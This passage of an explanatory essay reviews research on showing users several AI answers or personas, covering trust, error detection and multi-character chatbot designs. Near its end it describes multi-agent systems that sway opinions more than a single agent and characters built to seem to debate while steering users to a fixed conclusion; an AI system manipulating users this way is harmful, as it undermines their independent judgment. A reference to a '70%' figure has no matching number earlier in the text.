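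People who saw conflicting passages thought less of the AI. Their comprehension scores were about the same with consistent and conflicting passages, but slightly better with conflicting ones after the researchers adjusted for how many passages were correct and which came first. This benefit appeared with two passages but not with three. In simulations using the same data, two passages helped at every level of model accuracy from 50% to 98%, while three were usually worse than one.

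The experiment also recorded how many people switched to the AI's answer when it differed from their own. When they saw one passage, or several that agreed, 54 of 57 switched. When they saw three passages and one contradicted the other two, 38 of 54 switched to the majority's answer. Disagreement among the passages therefore seems to have made people less willing to follow the AI.

But it didn't clearly make them better at telling when the AI was right. When the passages agreed, about 95% of people switched answers, whether the passages were right or wrong. When the passages conflicted, 71% switched to the majority answer if it was correct and 69% if it was incorrect. These groups are small, and the 69% comes from only 16 people, but the results suggest general skepticism more than better judgment. Some participants said they chose the passage that seemed more logical or fluent, and others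 counted which country appeared more often.

### When both answers are wrong

Comparing answers also works only if the model makes different mistakes each time. If a model gets 20 out of 100 questions wrong and repeats 14 of those errors on a second attempt, comparing the answers would expose only the other 6.

Suppose the second answers are also wrong 20 times, and that a second answer is correct whenever it differs from a wrong first answer. Then 6 of the second answers' errors must occur where the first answer was right. The user would see 12 disagreements, and the first answer would be right in half of them. In the other 88 cases the answers would agree, and 14 of those, or about 16%, would be wrong. Agreement would therefore lower the chance of an error only from 20% to about 16%, although the user might take it as confirmation.

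The 70% is only an illustration, and the real figure must vary by question. A model that picks at random between two plausible dates will often contradict itself, while one that has learned a common misconception may repeat it every time. The vehicle experiment suggests that asking differently could expose more errors than asking again. GPT-3.5 tended to get the 4Runner wrong when people pasted the full question, but it usually did better when they reworded the question or divided it into parts.

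Asking another company's model might also help, but perhaps less than expected. In *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?*, Ghosh and colleagues cite a test by Jiang and colleagues in which models from several developers all gave one of two answers when asked for a metaphor for time. Checking an answer against a source that wasn't written by a language model avoids this problem, but takes more effort than reading a second answer.

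### Several characters in one window

*Beyond the Monolithic Interface*, the review by Ghosh and colleagues, proposes a larger change, in which several characters answer the same message. In its sample design, a Skeptic, an Optimist, a Fact Checker and a Philosopher respond side by side, and users can follow up on any of their arguments. One model could write all four responses. Ghosh and colleagues distinguish this from systems in which several agents divide up a task, because its purpose is to show the user different points of view.

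The argument is that a single authoritative voice lets three kinds of harm reach users: they stop thinking problems through, their political views narrow, and they see fewer cultural perspectives. If so, changing that design might reduce all three. But the review accepts that some of the narrowing comes from training data and raters, which adding characters wouldn't change.

A designer would have to decide how many characters to include, how much they should disagree and whether to have them answer together or in turn. Someone would also have to choose the characters, and users might be able to change them. Each character would need a label on the screen, perhaps a name, profession or political view. Some characters could speak first or have more influence, and others could join or leave during the conversation.

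The review takes many of its ideas from multiplayer games, where a healer and a fighter have different information and need each other's help. Games in which a player controls a group typically have three to five active characters. That many answers may be too many for factual questions, since Lee and colleagues found no benefit from a third passage. Answers from different roles might be easier to tell apart than three similar texts, but they would take longer to read. A chatbot's user would also have to combine the information alone, whereas players in a multiplayer game help each other do this.

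The review has no participants of its own and ends with a research agenda, so the evidence comes from studies of related designs. In one, Xi and colleagues (2026) tested a Socratic chatbot, which asks probing questions instead of supplying answers, with 94 university students. Those who used it got higher marks on their research projects and scored higher on reflective thinking. The result is promising for education, but the chatbot had only one voice, so the study supports holding back the finished answer and doesn't show whether adding characters helps.

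The interface could also ask for the user's opinion before showing the AI's. The review describes a system by Ye and colleagues (2026) in which users commit to a position and then see counterarguments. Answering first would let people compare the reply with their own opinion, but many would probably skip this extra step if they could.

Research on groups of AI voices is less reassuring. Song and colleagues (2025) found that several AI agents shifted people's opinions on topics such as self-driving cars and violent video games more than a single agent did. Younger people and those with less education were more susceptible. The review first describes the agents as having distinct stances and cites the result in support of showing several perspectives, but later cites the same study as evidence that groups of similar agents create pressure to conform. Under the second description, the finding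 is a warning, because four characters who agree on a mistake could be more persuasive than one assistant making it.

It may also be hard to make the characters disagree on substance. The review cites Shi and Haupt (2026), who asked language models to represent the views of 277 professional philosophers. The models' answers agreed on questions that divide real philosophers. A Skeptic and an Optimist written by one model could similarly differ in tone but share its assumptions. Better training might help, since researchers have built systems that combine a main model with smaller ones trained on text from different communities. But they have mostly tested them with automatic scores or expert ratings, so little is known about what ordinary users would do with the results.

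Even good disagreement could lose its effect. The review warns of "persona fatigue", in which users learn to predict a character's objections and stop paying attention to them. A company could also create characters that appear to debate a question but always steer the user toward the same conclusion. Users might find this bias harder to notice than a single assistant's, because they would think they had already heard the other side.
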